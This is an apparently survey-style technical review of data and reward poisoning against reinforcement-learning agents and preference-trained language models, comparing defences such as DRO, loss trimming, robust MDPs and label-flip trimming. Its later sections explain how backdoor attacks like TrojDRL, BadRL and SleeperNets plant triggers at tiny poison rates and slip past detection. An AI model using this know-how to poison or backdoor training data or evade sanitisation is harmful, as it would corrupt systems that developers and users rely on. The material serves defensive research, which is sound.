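Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, simulate attackers who falsify the rewards of a decision-pretrained transformer. This agent uses the same type of network as a language model and is trained on many related tasks. On a new task, its parameters stay fixed, and it infers the best action from the history of its own actions and rewards. False rewards in that history can mislead the agent without changing its parameters. The damage is less lasting than that of a poisoned training set, because the false rewards no longer affect the agent once it starts a new history.

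Sasnauskas and colleagues trained the agent on 200 tasks at once and gave each task its own attacker. The attackers learned by trial and error which false rewards made the agent earn the least, and incurred a penalty for exceeding a budget. Meanwhile, the agent learned to identify the best action from the falsified history. A serious limitation is that developers need to know the best action in every training task.

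In the main test, the agent chose among five options 500 times. Each option had a fixed average reward between 0 and 1, and the attacker could falsify each reward with a probability of 40 per cent. The measure was regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167.

Most of the attackers were fixed, meaning they added the same amount to an option's reward whenever they attacked. Adaptive attackers could adjust their behaviour to the agent's earlier actions. The table compares agents trained against each kind with the original transformer and with a conventional algorithm that discards each option's highest and lowest rewards before averaging.

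| Attack in the test | Regret after training against fixed attackers | Regret after training against adaptive attackers | Regret of the original transformer | Regret of the trimming algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 21.3 | 12.1 | 15.8 |
| Fixed attacker | 22.8 | 38.0 | 61.6 | 88.4 |
| Adaptive attacker | 88.1 | 37.1 | 97.9 | 85.1 |
| Random amounts added to each option | 39.7 | 41.4 | 37.3 | 32.0 |

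The agent trained against fixed attackers did very well against fixed attackers, including ones it had not been trained against. In tests by Sasnauskas and colleagues, its regret was between 23.8 and 29.8 against fixed attackers trained to mislead other algorithms. Adaptive attackers removed nearly all of the benefit. The difference between 88.1 and 97.9 is well within the margin of error, and the trimming algorithm did about as well without training.

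The result for random amounts is more surprising, since they were not optimised to do harm. Neither trained agent did better against them than the original transformer, and the trimming algorithm beat all three. The trained agents had presumably learned what an optimised attack looks like, and random amounts look different. Training on random amounts instead worked less well against fixed attackers aimed at the original transformer, leaving a regret of 40.3, compared with 24.1 after training on optimised attacks.

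The size of the attack mattered less than its type. After training with a budget of 1, the agent had a regret of 28.5 against optimised fixed attackers with a budget of 3 and 34.9 against those with a budget of 5, compared with 63.5 and 58.7 for the original transformer. But against attacks that used random amounts with a budget of 5, the trained agent's regret rose to 69.8, compared with 58.3 for the original transformer and 41.9 for the trimming algorithm.

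The method also worked in tasks where actions lead to new states, though by a smaller margin. In a small grid with two goals, the trained agent earned 242.2 per run against attackers aimed at it, and the original transformer earned 216.1. A conventional learning algorithm earned 237.2, but only after 100 practice runs in the same grid. With no attack, training against attackers lowered earnings from 306.8 to 267.4. All the attackers changed rewards, so the experiments don't show whether the agent would cope with false states or actions.

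### Working backwards from the poisoned rewards

A defender who knows the attacker's method well enough may be able to work out the original data. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker wants the agent to adopt a particular policy and makes the smallest overall change to the rewards that puts this policy ahead of every alternative by a fixed margin, called the attack parameter. The defender knows how actions lead to new states, but sees only the poisoned rewards.

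Suppose the warehouse robot can take aisle A, B or C, whose true values are 2, 6 and 1 per trip. The attacker wants the robot to take A, so A must appear better than the other aisles by at least 1. The smallest change that achieves this raises A to 4.5 and lowers B to 3.5. Aisle C is already far enough behind and stays at 1. A robot that acts on these numbers will always take A, which is still worth only 2 per trip.

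A defender who knows that the margin is 1 and sees that B is exactly 1 behind A can infer that the attacker may have raised A and lowered B by the same unknown amount. The attacker had no reason to change C. If the robot takes A more often than B, its true earnings could be arbitrarily low, because the unknown amount has no limit. If it takes them equally often, the amount cancels out and the robot earns 4 per trip whatever the attacker did. This is the best guarantee available here, and it recovers half of the earnings lost to the attack.

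Banihashem and colleagues prove a general version of this guarantee. The defended policy's true return is never lower than its return under the poisoned rewards. But the defence doesn't always beat doing nothing. In some environments, depending on how actions affect later states, the true rewards could make the defended policy worse than the attacker's policy by any amount.

When the defender doesn't know the margin, the method needs an upper limit on it. With a limit of 2, the robot's operator would still find the gap of 1 suspicious and reach the same policy. With a limit of 0.5, the gap would look too wide to be the attacker's work, and the robot would take A every time. Banihashem and colleagues prove that when the limit is too low, the defence always returns exactly the policy the attacker wanted. A generous limit lowers the robot's reward if nobody has poisoned the data. If 4.5, 3.5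 and 1 were the true values, splitting trips between A and B would earn 4 instead of 4.5.

In a simulated environment with four states, the attacker's policy had a true score of −0.42, the defended policy scored 0.03 and the best policy 0.34. The defence also improved scores in two larger environments, one with 9 states and one with 18, whenever the limit was high enough.

An attacker who knows about the defence can get round it in at least two ways. It can choose a margin above the defender's limit, which requires larger changes to the rewards, or it can change some rewards slightly more than necessary. If C were also better than A, the attacker could push C 1.1 behind A instead of 1, and the defender would assume C's value had not been changed. Banihashem and colleagues leave attacks with a different structure to future work, but their tests with random noise point to the same weakness.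 Noise added after the attack made the defence less effective by blurring the exact gaps, although the defended policy still did better than the attacker's. Accepting less exact gaps helped, but could make the policy worse when there was no noise.

### Removing the preferences that could do most harm

Language models also learn from pairs of answers in which people have labelled one as better than the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on these labels. An attacker can poison the data by flipping labels, without writing any new text. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents a defence for a simplified model in which a few hundred fixed features of each answer determine how likely the model is to give it.

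In this simplified model, flipping a label changes the training gradient by an amount that depends only on the difference between the two answers. The defender can calculate the size of this effect for every pair before training, and it is the same whether or not the attacker has flipped the label. The defence removes the K pairs with the largest effect, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. It doesn't try to identify which labels are false. The defence guarantees a limit on how far training can drift from the clean result, but only if the attacker flips at most K labels.

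Yang and colleagues tested the defence on 160,000 comparisons, of which the attacker flipped 30 per cent. They measured how far the model's choices diverged from those of a model trained on clean labels, where 0 means no difference. Noise correction, in the last column, is an earlier method that assumes random flips at a known rate.

| How the attacker chose the labels | No defence | Trimming | Noise correction |
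|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| Largest individual effect | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.304 |
| To steer the model towards a chosen policy | 0.289 | 0.335 | 1.079 |

Each defence did best against the attack it was designed for. When the attacker flipped the labels with the largest effect, trimming removed all of them. The remaining divergence of 0.018 came entirely from the loss of useful data, and trimming clean data by the same amount produced the same divergence. The steering attacker chose flips for their combined direction instead of their individual size, and trimming removed only 42 per cent of them. About 25 per cent of the remaining labels were therefore still false, and the model ended up further from the clean result than with no defence. Noise correction was the best method against random flips and by far the worst against steering.

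A penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point worked better against steering. It reduced divergence to 0.130 on its own and to 0.118 when combined with trimming. But the penalty also moves the model away from the clean result when nobody attacks. In tests with fewer flipped labels, the defences could change the model more than the attack did, so they are a poor choice against sparse flips.

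### How closely the assumed attacker has to match

All four defences depend on the real attacker resembling the assumed one, some much more closely than others. The classifier of Geiping and colleagues withstood attacks that used different algorithms from the one in training. Those attacks were still similar, since each made small changes to a limited number of images and left the labels alone. The agent of Sasnauskas and colleagues coped with new targets and larger budgets, but not with attackers that responded to its behaviour. The defence of Banihashem and colleagues needs the closest resemblance, because it depends on the attacker changing no reward more than necessary.

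This makes it hard to choose an attacker to train against. In ordinary adversarial training, developers look for the strongest attack and expect it to cover weaker ones. That worked for gradient matching but not for reward poisoning, where an agent trained on optimised attacks did no better against random changes to rewards than an agent without adversarial training.

None of the experiments tested a delayed attack. Geiping and colleagues presented the target or trigger as soon as training ended, and the attackers in the reward experiments did their harm within the same run. The experiments covered the other three properties unevenly.

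| Defence | Sparse | Hidden | Weakly structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons in every batch (Geiping and colleagues) | Yes, with 1 per cent of images in the main tests | Partly: the changes were faint, but filters found some of them | No, each test used one known method |
| Practice on falsified rewards (Sasnauskas and colleagues) | No, 10 to 40 per cent of steps | No, there was no check to evade | Partly, with adaptive attackers |
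| Working backwards (Banihashem and colleagues) | No, the attacker could change any reward | No, the attack leaves exact gaps that the defence looks for | No, the defence requires a fixed structure |
| Trimming preferences (Yang and colleagues) | No, 30 per cent of labels in the main tests | No, the defence does not check for false labels | Partly, with random flips |

Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest training on a mixture of fixed and adaptive attackers and on several poison rates, but they have not tested this. It would probably worsen performance in some settings, because the agent trained against adaptive attackers did worse than the one trained against fixed attackers, both when nobody attacked it and when a fixed attacker did.

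## What does worst-case optimisation do with data that are already poisoned?

Developers who train a model against a simulated attacker have to guess what the real one will do. Robust optimisation instead prepares the model for the worst case in a set of possibilities, but developers usually build that set around their training data, which may already be poisoned.

Machine-learning researchers mostly use a form of worst-case optimisation called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) defines it as the search for decisions that perform best under the worst probability distribution in an "ambiguity set". This set contains the distributions consistent with what the developer knows. In machine learning, these are usually distributions close to that of the training data. DRO is useful when a group of cases is rare in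 training but may be common later, because a model that performs well on average can still do badly on that group.

### Averaging the worst losses

The simplest form of DRO minimises the average of the worst share of losses, which statisticians call conditional value at risk. For n records and a share α, it is

average of the worst share = (sum of the αn largest losses) / αn

If every group makes up at least a share α of the data, no group's average loss can exceed this number. The developer can therefore protect every group without knowing which records belong to it.

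Suppose 10 of 1,000 training records are poisoned and have the highest losses. Ordinary training averages the loss over all the records, so the poisoned ones get 1 per cent of the weight. If a developer averages the loss over only the worst 10 per cent, which is 100 records, the poisoned ones get 10 per cent of the weight. With the worst 1 per cent, the model would train only on the poisoned records.

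*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) found a similar effect in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend within two years. Two forms of DRO were less accurate than ordinary training on the 5,049 training records, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. After the researchers removed the 1,000 records that an ordinary model fitted worst, both forms became stable and accurate. When they then flipped 20 per cent of the remaining labels at random, ordinary training was hardly affected, but both forms of DRO became much worse again. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) still cites this weakness as a reason to develop new methods.

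Poisoned records with low losses fall outside the worst 10 per cent, so they get no weight at first. This protection is probably temporary. If the model begins to get those records wrong, their losses rise until the records enter the worst 10 per cent, and training then makes the model fit them again.

### Discounting outliers first

Zhai and colleagues propose a fix called DORO. For each batch of training records, the algorithm sorts the losses, discards the fraction ε with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. With ε at 1 per cent, it would discard all 10 poisoned records in the example and average the 99 highest losses among the remaining 990. With ε at 0.5 per cent, five poisoned records would remain and get about 5 per cent of the weight.

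The table shows each model's accuracy on the group for which it did worst. In CelebA, the models classify photographs of faces by hair colour, and in CivilComments, they classify online comments as toxic or not.

| Dataset | Ordinary training (%) | Average of worst losses (%) | The same with DORO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.83 | 68.22 | 69.11 |
| CelebA | 53.94 | 66.44 | 72.17 |
| CivilComments | 64.62 | 63.90 | 68.00 |

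DORO did best on all three, although the margins of error overlap on CivilComments. Zhai and colleagues used group labels, which many developers lack, to choose the best settings and the best version of each model. They also studied errors already in the datasets, not records an attacker had designed to have ordinary losses.

The developer has to choose ε without knowing the true share of outliers, but Zhai and colleagues' theory requires ε to be at least that large. A larger value protects better against poison but discards more honest records. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy peaked at an ε of 0.5 per cent, and setting ε too high lowered both worst-group and average accuracy.

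Other researchers changed how DRO measures the distance between distributions. Many versions use the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the share of data that must move by how far it must move. Moving one record in a thousand by 1,000 units therefore counts as much as moving every record by one unit. A single extreme record can push the observed data so far from the clean data that the ambiguity set excludes the clean distribution.

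*Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld, 2021) proposed a distance that ignores the share ε of the data that adds most to the distance. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) used it to build a form of DRO that allows an ε of up to 49 per cent. The method assumes a limit on how widely the clean data spread, since otherwise a distant outlier could be genuine. For losses that change gradually with the data, the guaranteed limit on the error grows with √(dε), where d is the number of dimensions in the data. To get the best bounds, the developer must know roughly how large the small disturbances are, and either the poison rate or the spread of the clean data. Knowing only upper limits on all three gives a weaker guarantee.

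Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, criticise both repairs. DORO's guarantee applies to the exact solution of its optimisation problem, and nobody has shown that its algorithm finds or comes close to that solution. They object that the Wasserstein method ignores the wrong records. If the allowed disturbance shrinks to zero, the method considers every way of removing a share ε of the data and optimises for the worst one, which is to remove the records with the lowest losses. In the example of 1,000 records, the method would ignore the 10 records that the model fits best and keep all the poison. The assumed limit on spread reduces the harm that very distant outliers can do, but doesn't help against poison within the normal range.

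Li and colleagues separate poisoning, which happens before training, from later changes in the data. Their attacker can inspect the clean sample and replace a share ε of it with anything. Their method covers models whose answer depends on a weighted sum of the inputs, with a loss that can't rise too steeply. For these models, preparing for later changes amounts to adding a penalty on large weights. That leaves ordinary training on poisoned data, which the method handles by replacing the plain average in each update with a robust one that a few extreme records can't move far.

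The remaining error grows with √ε and, unlike the earlier bound, doesn't depend directly on the number of dimensions. Li and colleagues describe this as the first rigorous guarantee with an efficient algorithm for both problems together. The guarantee doesn't cover neural networks or sequences of decisions, and the developer must supply ε. Because of the square root, sparse poisoning keeps more influence than its rate suggests. Reducing the rate a hundredfold, from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, lowers the error bound only tenfold.

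Work published in 2026 extends the guarantees but keeps similar conditions. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) divides the data into blocks, limits the size of the losses in each block and takes the median of the blocks' estimates, which a minority of bad blocks can't move far. However, the guarantee assumes an "oblivious" attacker, who chooses the corruption without seeing the data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) designs the ambiguity set for the particular loss the developer wants to reduce. Its framework can handle both outliers and data in which each record depends on the one before. This could make it useful for reinforcement learning, but the paper's experiments on outliers used regression.

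*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) makes another form of DRO practical to compute, but for contamination that appears after training. It also warns that developers who choose a tolerance without validation or expert knowledge can justify overly cautious policies. This is a particular problem with poisoning, because a validation set from the same source as the training data may be poisoned too.

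The harm outliers do depends on their position as well as their number. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (2026) gives less weight to records that are improbable under the model, so outliers far from the bulk of the data have little influence. A hidden attacker places them among ordinary records, where this weighting has much less effect.

### Removing the highest losses

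Loss trimming does the opposite of averaging the worst losses, because the developer removes the records with the highest losses and trains on the rest. Shen and Sanghavi introduced the version for neural networks in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018). They trace the idea to a 1984 method by the statistician Peter Rousseeuw, who fitted a line to the points closest to it and ignored the others.

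Ideally, the developer would compare every possible subset of the records and keep the one that a model can fit best. That takes too much computation, so Shen and Sanghavi alternate between selecting a fixed share of records with the lowest losses under the current model and training a new model on them. The method depends on their observation that, in several settings, networks learn clean records sooner than bad ones. The bad records therefore have higher losses early in training, before the network memorises them.

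The researchers tested trimming on a backdoor in CIFAR-10, with watermarked images equal to 5 per cent of one class. Across four pairs of classes, the attack succeeded 96.3 to 98.1 per cent of the time after ordinary training and 0.1 to 1.3 per cent of the time after trimming. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 90 per cent. Trimming removed 2 per cent of the training set, roughly four times as many images as the attacker had planted. It performed poorly when the researchers trained the network fully before removing any images.

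Trimming can also help when bad records are plentiful. When 40 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels were systematically wrong, it raised accuracy from 62.03 to 81.01 per cent, compared with 90.14 per cent for training on the clean records alone. In these tests, Shen and Sanghavi kept a share of the records 5 percentage points below the true clean share, so they needed a fairly good estimate of that share. Larger errors in the estimate could make trimming harmful when few records were clean. In a set of handwritten digits with 30 per cent of the labels correct, accuracy was 80.87 per cent without trimming, 84.54 per cent when 25 per cent of the records were kept, and 68 per cent when only 15 per cent were kept.

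*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) found the same difficulty with TRIM, an earlier trimming method. Underestimating the poison rate left poison in the data, overestimating it removed useful records, and both mistakes raised test error.

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), which introduced TRIM, proves a guarantee that holds no matter how the attacker makes the poison. If an attacker adds 10 records to 1,000 clean ones and the developer keeps the 1,000 that fit best, at least 990 of these must be clean, and the model fits those clean records well. The guarantee doesn't cover the ten clean records that the poison may have displaced. If they are the only records of the cold-store aisle in the warehouse robot's log, the robot may still fail there.

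Trimming can increase the poison rate when the poisoned records have ordinary losses. Suppose again that 10 of 1,000 records are poisoned, but that the 200 with the highest losses are all clean. Removing those 200 leaves 10 poisoned records among 800, which raises their share from 1 to 1.25 per cent. Removing 200 records at random would leave the share at about 1 per cent.

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) found that, across nine attacks, the average loss on backdoored images fell much faster than on clean ones in the first few rounds of training. A network quickly learns that a trigger predicts a label, because that rule is simpler than recognising the object. Removing the images with the highest loss would then discard clean ones first. The defence built on this finding looks for poison among the images with the lowest loss.

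These results seem to contradict those of Shen and Sanghavi, but the speed of learning depends on the attack. *BackdoorBench* (2024), which compares many attacks under the same conditions, found that networks usually learn poisoned images faster than clean ones, and that the difference grows with the poison rate and the strength of the trigger. In some tests of BadNets, a simple patch attack, the network learned the poisoned images more slowly but still acquired the backdoor. Shen and Sanghavi planted few watermarked images, which may be why trimming worked so well. Sparse poison is therefore not always harder to trim, but the developer can't tell in advance whether its losses will be high or low.

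In language models, too, the effect of removing high-loss examples depends heavily on when researchers measure the losses. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on data that included 100 poisoned examples with wrong labels. Removing the 6.3 per cent of examples with the highest losses and retraining reduced the misclassifications the attacker wanted to 35.2 per cent, and lowered validation accuracy by 3 per cent. After too little training, all examples had high losses, and after too much, the poisoned ones had low losses as well.

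An attacker can also design poison to pass filters meant to remove it, as Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) showed in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Trimming made matters worse in an experiment on a world model, which predicts the results of an agent's actions.

Reinforcement learning makes this harder because rare events often matter most. In the robot's log, an accurate record of a collision has a reward of −100 and will probably have a high loss early in training. Trimming could remove such records and prevent the robot from learning to avoid collisions. DRO would emphasise them, but it would also emphasise a false reward of −100. Neither method can distinguish accurate records from false ones by their loss alone.

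### Robust planning around a false estimate

False records can also mislead a robust Markov decision process, because its set of environments is built around an estimate from the log. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) reports that developers usually use a confidence region as the set, which contains the true probabilities with high confidence if the data have not been poisoned.

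A common set, which *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2019) uses, limits the total absolute difference from the estimate:

|p₁ − p̂₁| + |p₂ − p̂₂| + … ≤ ψ

Here p̂₁, p̂₂ and so on are the estimated probabilities of the possible next states, p₁, p₂ and so on are the alternatives, and ψ is the radius of the set.

Suppose the robot's log contains 20 records of driving into a narrow aisle. The aisle was blocked in 6 of them and clear in 14, matching the true probabilities of 30 and 70 per cent. An attacker changes the next state from "blocked" to "clear" in 5 of the 6 blocked records. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of attack, in which the attacker can replace the next state and the reward but not the original state or action.

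The log now shows one blockage in 20, so the planner estimates a probability of 5 per cent. The probabilities of blockage and no blockage have each moved by 0.25, a total difference of 0.5. With a radius of 0.2, the planner considers blockage probabilities of up to 15 per cent, which excludes the true value of 30 per cent.

This can change the robot's choice. Suppose the aisle is worth 10 if clear and −20 if blocked, while a longer route is always worth 4.

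| Log and radius | Highest blockage probability considered | Worst-case value of the aisle | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest log, radius 0.2 | 40% | −2 | Longer route |
| Poisoned log, radius 0.2 | 15% | 5.5 | Aisle |
| Poisoned log, radius 0.7 | 40% | −2 | Longer route |

With the poisoned log and a radius of 0.2, the planner calculates an average of at least 5.5 per trip from the aisle, but the true average is 1. The attacker needed to change only five of the 100,000 records (0.005 per cent), because all five concern the same state and action. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* identifies a similar difficulty with rewards. The learner has to make a separate estimate for each state and action, and the attacker can choose which estimates to corrupt.

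More data don't necessarily help. The radius of a confidence region normally shrinks as records accumulate, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. With 2,000 records of the aisle instead of 20, it might fall from 0.2 to 0.02. If the attacker still controlled a quarter of the records, the estimate would be as wrong as before, but the planner would guard against a much smaller range of values around it.

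A wider set works if the operator knows how many records the attacker could have changed. Replacing k of n records for the same state and action moves the estimate by at most 2k/n. Adding 2k/n to the radius needed for honest data ensures that the set covers the true probabilities whenever the original set would have covered them without the attack. In the example, the new radius is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, and the robot goes back to the longer route.

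But the operator doesn't know which records are false, so they would have to widen the set for every rarely recorded action. If another aisle really is blocked only 5 per cent of the time, the robot will avoid it too and give up 4.5 per trip. A limit on the total number of false records is less useful than a limit for each action, since the attacker can concentrate the false records on one action.

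Most research on robust Markov decision processes doesn't address data that are already poisoned. *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Data Sources* (2023) observes that earlier offline work typically assumes a dataset drawn from the environment at the centre of the uncertainty set. *ORVIT* (2025) considers robustness to changes after training not directly comparable with robustness to corrupted training data. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) describes how developers fit a model of the environment to the dataset and often use several such models to build the uncertainty set. Differences between the models help to show where data are scarce, but if all the models are trained on the same false records, they may all give the same wrong answer.

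One remedy is to make the estimate more robust. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) gives less weight to transitions where the model's uncertainty is higher, so that a few false records in a thinly covered part of the log have less influence. It then builds the set around this estimate and plans for the worst case. The drawback is that clean records of rare situations also count for less.

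The operator can also take the centre of the set from a source the attacker can't reach. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (2022) notes that the central model can be a simulator instead of the process that generated the data. For the warehouse, the operator might use a trusted simulator or supervise some new test drives. Changes to the old log would then not affect the centre. With only 20 supervised drives the set would have to be wide, but its width would reflect ordinary sampling error, which more drives would reduce.

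## Why can a few poisoned records be enough?

Five false records among 100,000 were enough to send the robot into the narrow aisle, because its estimate for that aisle was based on only 20 records. An attacker who can choose which records to change only has to outweigh the records that affect one decision, however large the dataset is. Experiments on game-playing agents, simulated robots and language models show that sparse poisoning often works, although several also show it failing.

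### How many records change a decision

Suppose the robot can turn left or right at a junction. Turning left is slightly better, with a Q-value 0.2 higher than turning right. The log contains 20 records of turning right there, and the agent's estimate for that action is the average of their 20 targets. An attacker adds 1 to the reward in some of them. Each false reward raises the average by 1/20, or 0.05. Four false rewards make the two actions look equally good, and five, which change only 0.005 per cent of the log, make turning right look better.

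In general, the agent switches to the worse action when the number of altered records, k, satisfies

k > n × g / d

Here n is the number of records of the worse action in that state, g is the true gap between the two actions, and d is the amount the attacker adds to each reward. The formula doesn't include the size of the log, so if the log had 10 million records but still only 20 of the right turn, five false rewards would be enough, a poison rate of 0.00005 per cent.

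With larger changes, an attacker needs even fewer records. The robot receives 10 for a delivery and −1 for an ordinary step, so an attacker could change a −1 to 10 without adding a new value to the log. That adds 11 to the reward, and 20 × 0.2 / 11 is about 0.36, so one record is enough. A rule that only deliveries can earn 10 would detect this change.

The formula assumes that the agent keeps a separate average for each state and action. A neural network learns about similar states together, so accurate records of nearby junctions may dilute the false ones, or the false ones may distort the estimates for nearby junctions.

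### How a false value spreads

An inflated value at the junction also raises the targets for the states that lead to it, so it can change decisions in places where every record is accurate.

Suppose the attacker adds 11 to five of the 20 rewards. The estimate for turning right rises by 2.75, which puts it 2.55 above the estimate for turning left, so the junction looks 2.55 better than it is. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action that leads directly to the junction looks 2.52 better than it is. The false gain shrinks by 1 per cent with each further step back, to 2.31 ten steps from the junction and 0.93 a hundred steps from it. If the robot has to choose between two routes ten steps before the junction, it will now take the one that leads there even if the other is better by 2.

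These figures assume that the earlier actions always lead to the junction. An action that leads there only half the time passes on only half the false gain.

This spread increases the damage, but it also makes the attack easier to notice because the robot's ordinary performance gets worse. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would prefer the false value to affect only a few chosen situations.

### Backdoors in agents that learn by acting

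A trigger creates such a situation. If the honest data contains no yellow stickers, the attacker's records are the robot's only direct evidence about what to do when one appears, and there are no clean records of that state for them to outweigh.

In *TrojDRL* (2019), Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues tested this on agents that learned to play five Atari games. Each agent trained on 80 million game states. In 20,000 of these, the attacker put a small grey square in the corner of the screen and changed the rewards to favour one action.

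*BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2024) cut the poison rate to about a tenth of that. The attacker poisoned only states in which the wrong action would greatly reduce the agent's future reward, and used a trigger optimised for the task. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) then tested a new attack on a wider range of tasks.

| Attack | Tasks | Poison rate | Return without the trigger | Attack success rate | False rewards | Defences tested |
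|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiourti and colleagues | Five Atari games | 0.025% | Similar to clean training | 99–100% | Within the normalised range, −1 to 1 | Defences designed for classifiers |
| Cui and colleagues | Four Atari games | 0.002–0.003% | 94–100% of normal | 100% | Plus or minus the task's smallest positive reward | Neural Cleanse and sanitisation |
| Rathbun and colleagues | Two Atari games, car racing, motorway merging, robot navigation, bitcoin trading | 0.005–0.5% | At least 96.5% of normal | 100% | No limit | None |

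Tiny poison rates don't make these attacks easy to carry out. In all three studies, the attacker changed records while the agent was collecting them or soon afterwards, which requires access to the training system or the simulator. The strongest versions of the two earlier attacks could also override the agent's actions during training. Cui and colleagues further assume that the attacker can practise in a copy of the environment, which Rathbun and colleagues consider unlikely when a company trains an agent in its own private environment.

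There is little evidence on defences. Kiourti and colleagues report that defences designed for classifiers failed, but their evidence mainly concerns untargeted attacks, which make the agent act almost at random instead of choosing one action. Those attacks needed 80,000 to 320,000 poisoned states, or 0.1 to 0.4 per cent.

Cui and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse, which searches for triggers, and a sanitisation method that projects the agent's observations onto a space considered safe. They say neither stopped their attack, but don't give success rates. They also note that sanitisation had worked against the attack of Kiourti and colleagues in earlier work, so a low poison rate alone doesn't defeat every defence. Neither Cui and colleagues nor Rathbun and colleagues tested adversarial training or robust optimisation. The grey square resembles the patches that spatial adversarial training weakened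 in image classifiers, but it is unclear whether that result would hold for an agent with false rewards.

Keeping poisoned rewards within an allowed range doesn't always hide them. The game Breakout awards points for breaking bricks and never takes any away, so a reward of −1 would stand out even though the learning algorithm accepts it.

### When fixed rewards are too weak

The two earlier attacks use the same false rewards throughout training, which doesn't always work. A fixed reward favours the attacker's action at one step, but another action may lead to much higher rewards later. Rathbun and colleagues prove that, for any fixed reward, there are tasks in which later rewards outweigh it and the attack fails. In other tasks, the false rewards make the agent prefer a slower route even when no trigger is present.

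Their experiments show the same problem. In the motorway task, with a poison rate of 0.5 per cent, a version of Kiourti and colleagues' attack succeeded 57.2 per cent of the time, while a version of Cui and colleagues' attack succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time. Neither version could override the agent's actions, and the second used a simple trigger instead of an optimised one, so the comparison understates what the original attacks could do.

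SleeperNets adjusts each false reward to offset what the agent expects to earn afterwards. It also adjusts the reward one step earlier, so that the poisoned state's value doesn't spread back to ordinary states. In theory, the best policy for ordinary states then stays the same. An attack can therefore control the agent when the trigger is present while leaving its normal return almost unchanged.

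The attack's changes to rewards can become arbitrarily large. Rathbun and colleagues call this its main limitation, since a developer who looks for outliers might notice it. Smaller rewards can make the attack less effective. In one set of tests on the motorway task, it succeeded 99.3 per cent of the time with a basic false reward of 10, but only 33.5 per cent with one of 5. The 33.5 per cent figure is an average of three runs with very different results.

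A limit on rewards could therefore stop some attacks, but probably not all. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* claims state-of-the-art performance under strict reward constraints for an attack that also tampers with the recorded actions.

The number of records needed also depends on the attack's quality. In the comparison by Cui and colleagues, the attack of Kiourti and colleagues succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time in Pong but only 16 to 35 per cent of the time in three other games. Rathbun and colleagues got more than 98 per cent from a weaker version of it in two of those three games. The most likely explanation is that Rathbun and colleagues used a poison rate of 0.03 per cent, while Cui and colleagues report rates of 0.002 to 0.003 per cent for their comparison. The simpler attack of Kiourti and colleagues seems to need more than 0.002 to 0.003 per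 cent.

### Choosing records in a fixed log

Two studies of offline learning tested whether some records in a fixed dataset are much more useful to an attacker than others. Both ranked records by their temporal-difference error, the gap between a record's target and the agent's current estimate. Records with larger gaps change the estimate more during training.

In *CS-GBA*, Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in data from three simulated robots. They changed 5 per cent of the records, chosen either at random or for their high errors. They trained the victim policies with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the Q-values of actions that are rare in the data. The table shows the policies' returns without the trigger and with it present at every tenth step.

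| Robot | Random records, no trigger | Random records, trigger | High-error records, no trigger | High-error records, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,485 | 2,972 | 3,430 | 452 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,796 | 3,310 | 4,726 | 2,873 |
| Hopper | 1,989 | 1,031 | 1,941 | 33 |

Choosing which records to poison made a very large difference for Walker2d and Hopper and a modest one for HalfCheetah. The attack's effect also depended on how often the trigger appeared. In Walker2d, the return was 452 when the trigger appeared every 10 steps and 3,166 when it appeared every 20. The study measures only returns, not how often the agent took the attacker's action.

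A poison rate of 5 per cent is not very sparse. In the warehouse log, it would be 5,000 records, a thousand times as many as in the junction example. The result therefore supports the claim that records differ in importance more strongly than the claim that a handful is enough. Raising the rate to 10 per cent reduced the return without a trigger to 2,382 for Walker2d and 937 for Hopper, which a developer would probably notice.

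The only defences in these tests were the learning algorithms. Besides conservative Q-learning, Zhao and colleagues tested two other methods that avoid actions unlike those in the data. All three were vulnerable, though the damage varied. Zhao and colleagues describe the attack as giving the poisoned records the maximum reward, but their algorithm uses a reward higher than 75 per cent of those in the dataset. Both values are within the dataset's normal range.

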